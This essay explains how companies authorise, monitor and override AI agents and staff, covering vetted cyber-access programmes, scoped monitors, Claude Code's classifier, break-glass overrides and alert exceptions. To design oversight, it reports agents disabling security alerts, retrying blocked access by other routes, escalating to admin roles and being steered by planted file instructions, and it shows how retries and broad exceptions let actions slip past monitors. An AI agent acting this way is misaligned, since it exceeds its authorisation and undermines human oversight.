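Roles work better as limits on what an agent can do. If the agent's account has no right to delete backups, any attempt to delete them fails and nobody needs to judge whether it was legitimate. In their voluntary *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA ask companies to limit an agent's access to what its intended tasks require. One reason is that agents with excessive privileges can amplify the damage from a single compromise, as NSA, Australian and other agencies had warned in joint guidance in April 2026 (NSA, 2026).

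The company could set the agent's account to expire at 5 a.m., so that the permission and the record end together. But permissions are usually too coarse to replace the record. A database can let an account delete customers-old, but it can't normally require a successful test of customers-new first.

The user's instructions to an agent are often the most detailed source of information about what has been authorised, and they require no extra paperwork. Anthropic found that when its classifier was given only the agent's commands, it blocked work that users had clearly asked for. However, a conversation shows what the user wanted, and the user may not have had the authority to order it. For example, the administrator might clearly tell the agent to delete the payroll database even though the head of IT never approved the deletion.

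Instructions in a conversation also have no end date. The Vanguard USA reports that one of OpenAI's agents cited an earlier instruction not to send certain Slack messages as justification for turning off automatic security alerts. The company could accept instructions in the conversation as authorisation for steps that are easy to undo, such as creating a folder, and require a separate record for steps that aren't.

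### Vetted-user programmes

AI companies have a similar problem with their customers, because a request to find a flaw in a program looks much the same from a defender as from a criminal. A safeguard that refuses such requests will block professionals doing authorised work, and the company usually can't see the contract that authorises it. OpenAI and Anthropic have responded by giving selected people and organisations access that they withhold from the general public.

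OpenAI introduced its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that the programme expanded in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Individuals verified their identity online, and businesses applied through an OpenAI representative. Approved users met fewer refusals when they used OpenAI's models for security education, defensive programming or responsible vulnerability research.

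A higher tier gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's model that refuses less security work. It can also help analyse a finished program without the source code, which is useful for examining malicious software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.4-Cyber for Improving Cyber Defense With AI*, OpenAI reserved its highest tiers for users willing to authenticate themselves as cybersecurity defenders.

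Later that month OpenAI opened the programme to vetted government bodies at every level, Gold (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*. It also promised access for critical infrastructure operators, including hospitals, school districts and water utilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*.

By August, OpenAI's security programme Daybreak had two tiers, Blue and Red, with the higher tier giving partners a more advanced cybersecurity model (Moon (2026), in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*). TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* identifies the model as GPT-5.6-Cyber and says it offers "high compliance" for authorised vulnerability research, meaning it seldom refuses such work. In September, OpenAI committed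 $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for defenders of essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*).

Anthropic has been more restrictive. Gold reports that, as of April 2026, it was releasing Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws, through a tightly controlled consortium called Project Glasswing. Anthropic argued that a more gradual approach was needed to slow an arms race with hackers who use AI. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told Gold that OpenAI did not think it alone should decide who gets access.

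A small consortium leaves many legitimate defenders facing refusals, while a programme with thousands of members has more accounts that a criminal could steal or obtain by deception. Choosing between them would require an estimate of how much harm each error does, and neither company offers one in these accounts.

Less is public about biology. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced an access programme in which vetted customers could use a less restricted model for life-science research and biodefence. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 allowed the company to give trusted users a model with reduced safeguards if other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and logging, gave equivalent assurance. These documents are old for this field, and biologists' access may have changed since.

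Vetted users remain subject to some oversight. In effect, they get fewer refusals in return for letting OpenAI see more of how they use its models. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI may limit the permissive models where it has little view of their use, especially for customers whose data it does not keep and those who reach its models through another company's platform.

OpenAI has since introduced a way to run automated safety reviews without keeping the customer's content. According to Snowflake, a data company that helped design it, customers investigate the alerts themselves and choose what to tell OpenAI. This protects confidential work, but because customers review their own staff and agents, OpenAI may learn little when the customer itself is at fault.

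Neither company seems to have published how often it wrongly refuses vetted professionals. The nearest figure is from early 2025, when Anthropic reported that classifiers designed to block help with chemical and biological weapons had increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of ordinary traffic. That increase is small on average, but it could still fall heavily on a few users. If one request in 200 came from a working biologist and all the extra refusals fell on those requests, the classifiers would refuse about three-quarters of them. The real distribution is probably less extreme, but the average alone can't rule this one out. To show that its vetting programme works, a company would have to publish the refusal rate for the same professionals before and after they joined.

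### Adding the scope of the job

Vetting makes it less likely that a user is a criminal, but a vetted tester may still attack a system whose owner never agreed to a test. The monitor needs the scope of each job to catch this.

Snowflake has tried this with its own staff. Its monitor reads the whole sequence of an agent's actions in two stages. A cheap model discards the sequences that look harmless, and a stronger one examines the rest using extra information, such as the person's role and what they have permission to test.

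The company ran the monitor for three weeks on about 6,000 sessions from people whose work included attacking systems to test them. The monitor initially found potentially risky activity by every user. After it took the authorised scope of their testing into account, it raised no alerts.

In a separate trial on about 12,000 sequences from engineering staff, the monitor flagged three people. In the one real case, an agent had shut down a process for all users of a shared cloud workspace. The other two people were doing software development that looked like network mapping, which attackers do before a break-in. Snowflake now checks about 18,000 sequences a day and flags fewer than 0.2%, or about 36 at most.

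This is encouraging, but a monitor that ignored everything the testers did would also have raised no alerts in the first trial. Snowflake, which plans to sell the product, does not report planting any actions outside the agreed scope, so the trial can't show whether the monitor would flag a tester who went too far. A better test would add a few sessions in which an agent attacks a system that is missing from its record, and count how many the monitor flags.

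### Arrested with a letter of authorisation

A valid authorisation doesn't help if the person responding to the alert rejects it. On 11 September 2019, two penetration testers from the security company Coalfire entered the Dallas County Courthouse in Iowa at night with written authorisation from the state's judicial branch. SoylentNews reproduces an account of what followed.

Deputies arrived within minutes, and the testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, showed them the letter. A deputy called at least one of the state court officials listed in the letter, who confirmed that it was genuine. The deputies were satisfied, but the sheriff then arrived and had both men arrested. He said that the courthouse was under his jurisdiction and that he had not authorised a break-in.

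Prosecutors charged them with third-degree burglary and possession of burglary tools, then reduced the main charge to trespass. Coalfire (2020) announced on 30 January 2020 that the county attorney had decided to dismiss the trespass charges. The two men sued, alleging wrongful arrest and defamation, and settled for $600,000 in January 2026. The case took more than six years to resolve, and the settlement doesn't establish who was legally right.

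The letter had a real author, and the deputies checked it, but there was still a dispute over whether state officials could authorise a break-in at a building that the sheriff regarded as the county's. An approver's name alone doesn't show that the approver had authority over the system, so the migration record states that the head of IT is responsible for both databases.

State officials made things worse by not telling the county about the test, so the people responding to the alarm had no notice of it. The documents also described the scope loosely. They permitted lock-picking to enter locked areas, but told testers to "talk your way into areas" and allowed only limited physical bypassing of barriers. The officials who had ordered the test apologised to the county, citing confusion over what Coalfire was going to do.

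The deputies' check was also weak because they called people listed in the letter itself, though this did no harm that time. A burglar could print a letter with an accomplice's number, so a reviewer should take the number from a directory, as specified in the migration record.

### Trusted software that attackers had altered

A monitor can also make the opposite mistake and accept an authorisation that doesn't cover the action. In March 2023, attackers inserted malicious code into the desktop program of 3CX, a company whose telephone software many businesses use. They did this before the program reached customers, so the updates carried 3CX's genuine digital signature, which computers use to check who published a file.

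Security products began raising alerts on the program around 22 March. Some customers took these for false alarms and asked about them on 3CX's forum. Their mistake was understandable, since they had chosen the software and its signature was valid. On 29 March, the security company CrowdStrike publicly reported that the alerts were caused by a real attack, and 3CX confirmed the compromise the next day.

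The signature showed that the file came from 3CX, but not that 3CX knew about everything in it. The customers had authorised a telephone program but had not authorised it to download further malicious code, so the downloads exceeded the scope of the authorisation even though the program was genuine.

A record that authorises software by name or signature will miss this. One that lists the expected behaviour, such as the servers that the program normally contacts, is more likely to catch it, though a legitimate update that adds a server would cause a needless alert. Asking the first question from the diagnosis section, whether the reported event happened, would also have helped. The customer's log was evidence of whether the program had contacted an unfamiliar server, and confidence in 3CX as a company was no substitute for it.

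Mandiant, the security company that investigated, traced the 3CX break-in to an employee who had installed a financial trading program. Attackers had altered that program too, and it also carried its publisher's signature.

### When an agent acts without instructions

An AI agent can exceed its authorisation without any attacker being involved. NIST, NSA and CISA's practices, published on 16 October 2026, give this a name. They define a control incident as one in which AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures defining the task's scope or ensuring human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the agent's operator nor an adversary directed it. (The agencies call the systems "super intelligence agents", but their definition covers any AI system that can carry out actions by itself in pursuit of a goal.)

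"Uninstructed" and "unauthorised" mean different things. The table applies the definition to four ways the agent might come to delete the company's backups.

| Why the agent deleted the backups | Authorised? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| It mistook them for old copies | No | Yes, if the loss is significant |
| An attacker had hidden an instruction in a file that the agent read | No | No, or at least not on account of this action |
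| The administrator told it to, without asking the head of IT | No | Probably not |
| The head of IT ordered it by mistake | Yes | No |

The backups are gone in every case, but only the first is clearly a control incident. The second row follows from a footnote in which the agencies count an action as instructed if planted instructions caused it, or if a model that someone deliberately sabotaged caused it. The Mitiga executive calls this a blind spot, because the definition doesn't cover a company's loss of data to a manipulated agent.

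The objection is fair from the victim's side, but it is weaker than it seems, because the deletion in the second row would very likely still be classified as a cybersecurity incident. The agencies use that category when a computer system or its information is the target, and call an event a control incident when the AI system is the source of the problem. The separation also helps anyone who wants to know how often agents depart from their instructions without outside interference.

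The definition would make a poor alert rule, though, and the agencies don't offer it as one. The night analyst needs an alert for each of the first three deletions, because at 3:20 a.m. nobody knows which explanation is right. An alert should therefore fire on any significant action that the record doesn't cover. The company can decide afterwards whether to count the action as a control incident.

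That later decision may have legal consequences. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* predicts that the practices, though voluntary, will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and that the definitions will influence contracts and insurance questionnaires. A company that never wrote down what its agent was supposed to do might then struggle to show that an action was uninstructed.

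### Vague boundaries

The agencies ask companies to give agents instructions that clearly identify the scope of the task and any restrictions. Their definition of a control incident also covers breaches of "implicit" policies, which nobody has written down. This is sensible when people review an incident, since an agent that destroys the backups has plainly done something wrong even if no rule mentioned them. But a monitor can't check an action against a policy that exists only in someone's head.

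Speaking about monitoring in general, Arora told The Indian Express that "a monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against." He expects companies to keep adding monitoring while checking agents against an unwritten sense of good behaviour. A language model acting as a monitor is especially prone to this problem, because it will give a verdict even if no one has told it what the agent may do.

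One of Arora's examples shows how hard it can be to write the missing rule. An OpenAI agent was supposed to summarise public data on medical spending. When an Australian government website denied it access by one route, it tried another. Arora argues that the monitor should have treated this as a red flag. But Sophos found that harmless coding agents now routinely try another method after a block, as one did when trying to install Python. A rule against every second attempt would therefore produce many needless alerts.

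A record can narrow the rule. The agent could retry on the systems listed in the record, but would have to stop when any other system refused access. The second attempt on the government website would then raise an alert, while a retry at copying a table to customers-new would not. The Python download would raise an alert only if nobody had listed the official Python website.

Arora also warns about agents that slowly gain access to more tools until they are doing far more than anyone agreed to, without any single step looking like an incident. End dates on permissions help because someone has to renew each permission or let it lapse. Arora is also concerned about harm spread over many small actions or many agents, and limits on quantity help with this. The word "once" in the migration record means a second full copy of the customer database would raise an alert, even if it went to the right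 place at the right time.

Precise records can also cause false alarms. The agent might need to restart a server that nobody thought to list, and the monitor would raise an alert even though the head of IT would have readily approved the restart. Listing every such step would make the record so long that people would approve it without reading it. It seems better to list destructive actions and data transfers exactly, and to use general terms for steps that are easy to undo.

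The company can check whether the record is worded precisely enough before relying on it. It could take 20 actions from past migrations, add a few that went too far, and ask the head of IT, the administrator and an analyst to judge separately which ones the record permits. Where they disagree, the record doesn't give the monitor a clear boundary to check, and the head of IT should rewrite that part before the work starts.

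## Choosing what happens when the alert fires

Even a precise authorisation record won't list every step, so some alerts will still fire on work that the head of IT would have approved. How much disruption these alerts cause depends on how the monitor responds. In the earlier example, it suspended the administrator's account, which stopped the migration for 55 minutes. Messaging the analyst instead would have avoided that delay, but if a thief had been using the account, it would have let them continue.

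### Eight responses

The table lists eight possible responses, roughly from lightest to strictest. The authoriser is the person who approved the work, here the head of IT.

| Response | Cost to an operator doing authorised work | What it prevents if the action is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Record the action in a log | None at the time | Nothing directly, but people can trace the damage later |
| Notify a reviewer while the action continues | Perhaps a call afterwards | Harm that takes longer than the reviewer needs to respond |
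| Ask the operator before the action runs | A minute at the keyboard, or hours if the operator is asleep | Slips and overreach by an agent, if the operator reads the question |
| Ask the authoriser through a separate channel | A wait until the authoriser answers | Use of a stolen account, overreach and some mistaken orders |
| Require a second person to approve | A wait until a qualified colleague is free | Harm that one dishonest or deceived person could do alone |
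| Delay the action for a fixed time | The length of the delay | Harm that somebody notices before the time runs out |
| Block the action | Finding another way, or getting someone to lift the block | That action, though perhaps not another route to the same result |
| Pause the whole job | Everything stops, possibly at a bad moment | Later steps as well as this one |

Asking the operator doesn't stop a thief using the operator's account, because the thief will answer yes. Calling the head of IT on a number from the staff directory avoids this problem.

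Requiring a second person also makes theft harder, because the thief has to control or deceive two people. It helps less against carelessness. In Anthropic's study, the paid testers blocked 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands. If two such testers had checked each command independently, at least one would have blocked it about 25% of the time (1 − 0.864² ≈ 0.25). In practice the gain could be smaller, because each person may assume the other has read the command. It would probably help if the second person had to look at the database and write down what the command should delete before seeing the first person's answer.

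Unlike the other strict responses, a delay doesn't require anyone's approval before the action goes ahead. This suits an action that can easily wait, such as deleting an old copy that nobody uses any more. But a delay only helps if somebody is watching, and a one-hour delay that starts at 3 a.m. will end while the head of IT is asleep.

Pausing the whole job is the strictest response, but it isn't always the safest. If the migration stops after the company has closed the old system and before the new one works, customers have neither. The administrator should therefore mark safe stopping points in advance. The monitor can then pause the job at the next one, unless the step in progress is the dangerous one.

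### A rule for choosing

The company should choose the lightest response that can still stop the harm in time, and a stricter one only if the extra harm it prevents outweighs the extra delay. The choice depends on how severe, reversible and fast the harm would be, and on how precise the alert is.

Severity and reversibility are closely linked, and Anthropic used a single scale from 0 to 10 for both when it graded harm in its flagged sessions. Overwriting a scratch file, which is fully reversible, scored 0. Deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and irreversible, company-wide harm, such as leaking all of a company's source code, scored 10. Similarly, Anthropic's coding agent can edit files inside a project without a check because developers can review those edits through version control, which keeps a history of changes.

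A notification is useful only if the analyst can act before the harm is complete. In the earlier example, the analyst took 25 minutes to get to the alert, while a database deletion may finish in seconds. The monitor has to hold an action that fast before it starts.

Applied to the migration, the rule gives very different responses to steps that all belong to one job.

| Step | If it is harmful | Response |
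|---|---|---|
| Copying the tables to customers-new, as recorded | Limited, since the data stays inside the company | Record it |
| Restarting a server that nobody listed | A short interruption | Notify the analyst |
| Deleting customers-old, as recorded | Permanent loss within seconds | Take a snapshot, then wait for the authoriser to confirm |
| Copying the tables to an address outside the record | Nobody can recall the data | Block it and notify the analyst |
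| Deleting the backups | Permanent loss, and no way to repair other mistakes | Block it and pause the job |

It can make sense to hold the deletion of customers-old but not the export to customers-new, even though both match the authorisation record. The head of IT may have named the wrong database, and only the deletion would make that mistake permanent.

If the company has a snapshot, a copy of the database at one moment, it can restore deleted data in a few hours instead of losing it permanently. The company has to store the snapshot where the agent's account can't delete it, and someone should check that it opens. The confirmation is still useful because a restoration disrupts the business and the snapshot might be faulty. A message that only reads "Approve deletion?" encourages people to approve by reflex. The message should also give the name of the database, the number of records in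 it, when a customer last used it and whether the test of the new copy worked, so the person can make a good decision easily.

The remaining problem is that the head of IT is asleep at 3 a.m. They could agree beforehand to take a call, or give the deputy the authority to confirm. Alternatively, the company could schedule the deletion for Monday morning and extend the record to cover it. This seems the best option, because everyone will be awake and keeping the old copy over a weekend does little harm, though the company has to protect two sets of personal data in the meantime.

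### What the choice costs each day

Suppose the monitor raises 20 alerts a day on authorised work, each question costs $20 in people's time, and each hold, which stops the work until a reviewer releases it, costs $500.

- Asking a question each time: 20 × $20 = $400 a day.
- Holding the work each time: 20 × $500 = $10,000 a day.

The difference is $9,600 a day, or about $3.5 million a year. To break even, the holds would have to prevent one $1 million loss every 104 days that the questions would not, so a company that expects one such attack a year should not hold everything.

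If two of the 20 alerts concern actions that nobody could undo, holding those two and asking about the other 18 costs 2 × $500 + 18 × $20 = $1,360 a day. That probably keeps much of the protection of holding all 20, at about a seventh of the $10,000 cost.

The precision of the alert comes in when the company decides which alerts deserve a hold. Let p be the share of these alerts that are real, L the loss from a harmful action, and e the extra share of harmful actions that a hold would stop compared with a question. A hold costs $480 more than a question, so it is worth using when:

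p × e × L > (1 − p) × $480

Suppose a hold stops an extra half of the harmful actions, so e is 0.5. The hold is then worthwhile if more than about one alert in 1,000 is real for a $1 million loss, or more than about one in 11 for a $10,000 loss. With the second check described earlier, about one alert in 22 was real, so the company should hold the action that could cost $1 million and ask about the one that could cost $10,000.

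All these prices are assumptions, and the $20 is the more doubtful of the two. It leaves out the effect on attention if one administrator gets all 20 questions. It also assumes that the operator is there to answer. If an agent asks a question at 3:20 a.m. and gets no reply for hours, the job is in effect on hold.

### How Claude Code handles a block

A block is less disruptive if the agent can continue the work another way. When the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the software sends the agent the reason and an instruction to respect the boundary in good faith, which means looking for a safer path rather than trying to get round the block. Because of this approach, which Anthropic calls "deny-and-continue", a wrongful block usually leads to only one retry.

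Anthropic gives examples from its own staff's use. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this, and the software prompted the user to decide what to do next. In another, a user wanted read-only access to billing information, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. Anthropic reports that in each example the agent either found a safer way or checked with the user. The company chose the examples, so they don't show how often agents respond this way.

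Claude Code limits retries. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, it returns to manual approval. If it is running non-interactively and can't ask anyone for approval, it ends the process.

False alarms alone should rarely trigger this limit. At the classifier's reported false alarm rate of 0.4%, 20 wrongful blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions. Three wrongful blocks in a row would be extremely unlikely if errors were independent, but they probably aren't, because the agent's next attempt often resembles the one just blocked.

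The limit also lets an agent retry a harmful action. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, which was the classifier's miss rate for overeager actions, the chance that at least one of three would succeed is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. The real chance is probably lower, because a classifier that has blocked one command will tend to block similar ones. But an agent may change its method completely, as Codex did when Sophos' software stopped its download, so the company in the example could count attempts on the same target as well as blocks in a row. Once the monitor has blocked the deletion of the backups, any further attempt on them would go straight to a person.

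Falling back to manual approval can also fail, since Anthropic's testers approved many dangerous commands. A prompt that appears only after three blocked actions may get more attention than the fiftieth routine prompt, but the published results don't cover this.

The classifier should never approve some actions, even if the user has approved them. These "hard denies" include sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This is a sensible compromise for data transfers, because it still allows the rare legitimate one without leaving the decision to the agent.

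Ending the process is harder to justify for a job like the migration. An agent running overnight with nobody to ask would stop wherever it was and leave the job half-finished. Anyone who runs an agent this way should make sure the work can stop safely at any step.

### Emergency overrides

An administrator repairing a failing server at 2 a.m. needs to be able to override a block within seconds. Hospitals faced this problem early, because a doctor may urgently need the records of a patient officially assigned to another doctor. They call this kind of override "breaking the glass", after the glass over a fire alarm.

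Ordinary access software either grants or denies a request. In *How to securely break into RBAC*, Ferreira, Chadwick and colleagues (2009) added a third option, an override called "break the glass". RBAC is role-based access control, which gives people access according to their job. The researchers were introducing the override at a Portuguese health care institution, where the law restricts genetic information to a small group of professionals. Those professionals had asked for it.

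For the failing server, an override could work like this:

1. The monitor blocks the repair, gives the reason and offers the override.
2. The administrator logs in again and writes a reason in a few words.
3. The system opens access to that server only, for two hours, and notifies the head of IT at once.
4. The system logs every command that the administrator runs under the override.
5. The access closes after two hours, unless the administrator gives a new reason.
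6. On the next working day, somebody else compares the commands with the reason and decides whether the override was justified.

Real systems have many of these parts. *Beskrivelse av de tekniske tilgangsrettigheter i elektronisk pasientjournal* describes access rights at a hospital trust in central Norway, where a "blue light" function lets authorised staff open records across departments. Staff must give a reason, and the system logs each document they open. They still can't open documents that the trust has specifically blocked. In *Heart disease severity level identification system on Hyperledger consortium network*, a design for sharing heart patients' data, an emergency team sets when access starts and ends.

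The hospital model needs some changes before a company copies it. A doctor who breaks the glass usually wants to read something, but an administrator may want to delete something, and a later review can't restore a database that has no backup. The override should therefore allow repairs but not the deletion of backups, much as the Norwegian function keeps some documents closed. AI agents shouldn't be able to use the override at all, because the written reason works partly by making a person put their name to it, and an agent can produce a fluent reason for anything.

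### When the exception becomes routine

The last of the six steps is the most likely to fail. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital's patient records system that relied heavily on overrides. Staff used the overrides too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. The log was huge, and many of the reasons recorded in it were stock phrases or gave no useful information. Rostad and Edsberg concluded that checking the log for misuse was infeasible.

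*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021) gives rounded, second-hand figures for a Norwegian study that is probably this one. Staff had used an override to open the records of about half of some 100,000 patients, and about 45% of users had used the override. If a reviewer spent one minute on each of 50,000 records, the work would take about 830 hours, or more than 20 working weeks, and a snooper's access would look much like everyone else's.

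If nearly half the staff need an override, the normal rules are more likely to be at fault than the staff. Rostad and Edsberg drew a similar lesson from the few informative reasons in the log, which showed needs that the ordinary rules should have met. Rostad's later doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), proposed fitting access to the steps of a patient's care. If a referral automatically gave the next doctor access, that doctor wouldn't need the override. The equivalent in the migration example is an authorisation record that covers the server restarts every migration needs.

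Another approach is to reduce the number of accesses that a person has to review. For *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) worked with the University of Michigan Health System, whose records software logged over four million accesses in one week. Their software searches the hospital's database for a link between the patient and the employee who opened the record. If Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, for example, that explains why he opened her record. It also counts as an explanation if he works in the same department as the doctor she saw. The software found explanations for over 94% of accesses, leaving less than 6% as potentially suspicious.

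This is a large reduction, but 6% of four million accesses is still 240,000 a week. Some of the explanations could also cover snooping. One type counts an access as explained if the same employee had opened the record before, so a snooper's first visit could explain all the later ones. A link in the database shows that someone could have had a reason to look, but a curious colleague in the right department would have the same link. The method seems useful for deciding what to review first, provided reviewers also check a sample of the explained accesses.

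Patients can help as well, because they know who has treated them. In Norway, they can use a national website to see who has opened their records. According to Norsk helsenett, which runs the country's health network, a look-up that the system marks as unusual stays marked until someone has established whether it was lawful. This is a good rule for a company to copy, because an override then stays flagged until someone reviews it.

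Better designs have not necessarily changed practice. Hystad (2014), in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, surveyed users and system administrators in Norwegian health care and used reports from a patient records database. Hystad found that staff still used overrides extensively eight years after Rostad and Edsberg's study, and that nobody systematically followed up the long logs. Norway's national audit office, Riksrevisjonen, also found no systematic follow-up of staff access at the hospital trusts it examined.

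### Blocking first or reviewing later

Whether to block first or review later depends partly on how much harm a delay could cause. Rostad's thesis, as Hystad reports it, contrasts patient records systems, which allow access in cases of doubt, with most other safety-critical systems, such as those in banking and air traffic, which deny it. Wrongly blocking access to a patient's record could lead to a death, which is a more serious harm than the privacy violation caused by wrongly allowing it.

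Acting first also suits work that is hard to predict. Fabbri and LeFevre point out that trainee doctors may change departments as often as once a week, so detailed rules soon go out of date. Strict rules can also lead people to use workarounds that make the log less accurate. In two of the four trusts that Riksrevisjonen audited, staff had borrowed one another's usernames and passwords. They may have done so for reasons unrelated to blocks, but their actions were then logged under the wrong name, which is worse for oversight than an override recorded under the user's own name.

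Reviewing actions later can't undo them by itself. It prevents harm mainly by deterrence, which requires a real chance of getting caught. When Norway's health inspectors examined two large hospital trusts in 2006, they found that clinical staff who snooped in patient records ran little risk of exposure, according to Helsetilsynet's *Elektronisk pasientjournal og taushetsplikt*. Deterrence also works only on people who have something to lose. An employee may fear for their job, but an intruder using a stolen account has much less to fear, and there is little reason to expect a later review to deter an AI agent.

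This favours blocking permanent deletions and transfers to unknown addresses, especially when an agent attempts them. Letting someone act first and reviewing it afterwards makes more sense when a known person is repairing a system and the company can reverse the steps. Even then, the company should allow no more overrides than it can review. If a manager can properly check five a day and administrators use 50, most won't be reviewed properly. The company should then find out which routine task keeps requiring them.

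## Silencing repeated alerts without losing the warning

Emergency overrides deal with unexpected blocks, but many needless alerts are predictable. Suppose the cloud provider's monitor can't read the company's authorisation record, and the agent copies 40 tables during the migration. If the monitor raises an alert on each table, the analyst gets 40 alerts about one approved job and will soon want to silence them. There are several ways to do this, and the quickest often hide the most information.

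### Six ways to quiet an alert

In this table, the security lead is the person responsible for the monitor.

| Method | What people can no longer see | Who should approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Group duplicates into one case | Differences between the alerts in the group | Whoever maintains the rules |
| Suppress the alert during planned work | A real attack of the same kind on the same system during those hours | The security lead, when the person running the work asks |
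| Set the alert aside for a fixed time | Anything new that it would have reported before the time runs out | The analyst on shift for up to an hour, the security lead for longer |
| Narrow the rule | Harmful actions that only the removed part would have caught, whoever carries them out | The rule's maintainer and a second engineer, after a test |
| Add a standing exception | Harm done through the exempted account, program or server, including by someone who has taken it over | The security lead, who also names an owner |
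| Switch the rule off | Everything that only this rule would have caught | The executive who would answer for the loss |

Grouping is usually the safest of these because somebody still sees the case. But if the software groups alerts by account alone, an alert about a 41st copy going to an unknown address will go unseen in a case the analyst has already read. Grouping by account, source and destination would put that alert in a new case.

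During planned work, the company should suppress only the rules that the work is expected to trigger. The migration doesn't involve guessing passwords, for example, so the rule that detects password guessing can stay on all night.

Operators in process plants can "shelve" an alarm, which silences it for a fixed time. The alarm comes back when the time runs out, so nobody has to remember to restore it. This suits a security analyst alone at 2 a.m. who can't reach anyone to approve a longer silence. However, an analyst who shelves the same alert every night has in effect created a standing exception that nobody is responsible for. The software should count these repeats and report them to the security lead.

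Narrowing a rule changes which actions trigger it, whoever performs them. The export rule might ignore copies between two of the company's own servers. Narrowing is better than a standing exception when the reason for silencing the alert applies no matter who carried out the action. An exception often rests on trust in a particular person or program, and that trust can become misplaced without anyone changing the rule. For example, a standing exception for 3CX's telephone program would have hidden the alerts on the version that attackers had altered.

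Switching a rule off can be right if a newer rule catches the same actions. The company should run both for a few weeks first and check that the new rule catches everything useful that the old one does.

### Working out whether an exception is worth it

The break-even rule for alerts also applies to exceptions. An exception is worth having when:

probability of harm that the exception would hide < saving / loss from a miss

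At $50 each, the 40 alerts on the migration cost $2,000. Grouping them into one case cuts that to $50, so an exception would save only $50 more. For a $1 million theft, the threshold is therefore still 1 in 20,000.

An exception for every job that exports and then deletes a whole database would fail this test at the earlier theft rate of one in 5,000, but an exception limited to jobs that match an approved record would pass, at about one in 90,000.

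If the provider's monitor also suspends the account, at a cost of $5,000, the threshold rises to about 1 in 200 and even the broad version would pass. But if the provider allows it, turning off the automatic suspension and keeping the alert would be better.

The saving is larger for work that repeats. A nightly copy to a reporting server that sets off one alert each time would cost $18,250 a year. An exception would break even if it added 1.8 percentage points to the yearly chance of an unnoticed theft. The actual increase depends mostly on how broad the exception is. An exception for everything the account does would let someone who steals the account export anything to anywhere, while one that covers only copies between company servers would give the thief much less to gain.

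An exception may lose fewer real alerts than the formula suggests, because reviewers would have missed some of them anyway. This is a poor reason to grant exceptions freely, since the company could fix the review queue instead.

### A bad exception and a good one

The easiest exception to write for the migration is "ignore this administrator". A much better one is "ignore this export, from this server, tonight".

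| | Ignore this administrator | Ignore this export, from this server, tonight |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Every alert on the administrator's account | The mass-export alert, when "migration-agent" copies tables from customers-old to customers-new |
| **Owner** | Nobody | The security lead, by name |
| **Reason** | "Too many alerts" | The approved migration, with a link to its authorisation record |
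| **Expiry** | None | Sunday 8 November 2026, 5 a.m. |
| **Recording** | Whatever the software does by default | The monitor logs every match but notifies nobody |
| **Test** | None | The harmful variants listed below still raise an alert |

The bad version is in force for 8,760 hours a year and the good version for five, so the time limit alone cuts exposure by a factor of about 1,750. The good version also covers fewer actions, which reduces exposure further.

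The destination may protect the company even more than the time limit. A thief who has taken over the agent's account can wait for the right night and start from the right server. But copying the data to customers-new would leave it inside the company, and sending it anywhere else would raise the alert. When choosing the scope, it helps to look for a condition like this, which a thief couldn't meet while still stealing the data.

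Here is a procedure that would produce the good version:

1. The administrator asks for the exception and describes the work that sets off the alert.
2. The security lead checks whether grouping the alerts would be enough.
3. If it wouldn't, the security lead limits the exception to one rule, account, source, destination and period, as far as the software allows.
4. The security lead names an owner, who will answer questions about the exception and decide whether to renew it.
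5. The owner writes down the reason in enough detail for a stranger to judge later whether it still holds.
6. An engineer sets the exception to end automatically and checks that the monitor still logs what it would have reported.
7. The engineer tests the exception before the work begins.

The test needs a small table of made-up records, so that no customer data is at risk. The engineer first makes a copy that the exception should cover and checks that nobody gets an alert. The engineer then changes one detail at a time:

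- the copy goes to a different address
- a different account makes it
- it starts from a different server
- it starts after the exception has ended.

Each of these should raise an alert. If one doesn't, the exception is broader than its description. Some software may allow exceptions only for whole accounts, in which case the copy to a different address won't raise an alert. The company could then exempt "migration-agent" for one night and disable the account in the morning, but this monitor wouldn't warn it if the agent sent the data somewhere else. Leaving the alert on and grouping the duplicates would probably be better.

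Expiry dates also stop exceptions from piling up. A company that adds one a week and removes none will have 156 after three years, and some of the people who asked for them will have left by then. If each lasts 30 days, about four will be in force at any time, which is few enough for someone to read. An exception may expire while the work still needs it, so the owner should get a reminder a few days before a long one ends.

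### The altitude warning at Guam

A temporary silence that nobody ended had far more serious consequences at Guam. At about 1:42 a.m. on 6 August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801, a Boeing 747, flew into a hill about three miles from the island's airport. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published its official report as *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000).

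Guam's approach controllers had software that gave a visual and audible warning when an aircraft was too low or about to be. It originally covered the area within 55 nautical miles of the radar. The controllers thought it produced too many false alerts, so their facility asked for a change, and a regional office of the FAA approved it. The new version, which went into operation in February 1995, gave no warnings within 54 miles of the radar. That left a ring one mile wide, which was less than 4% of the original area and far from the final approach to the airport.

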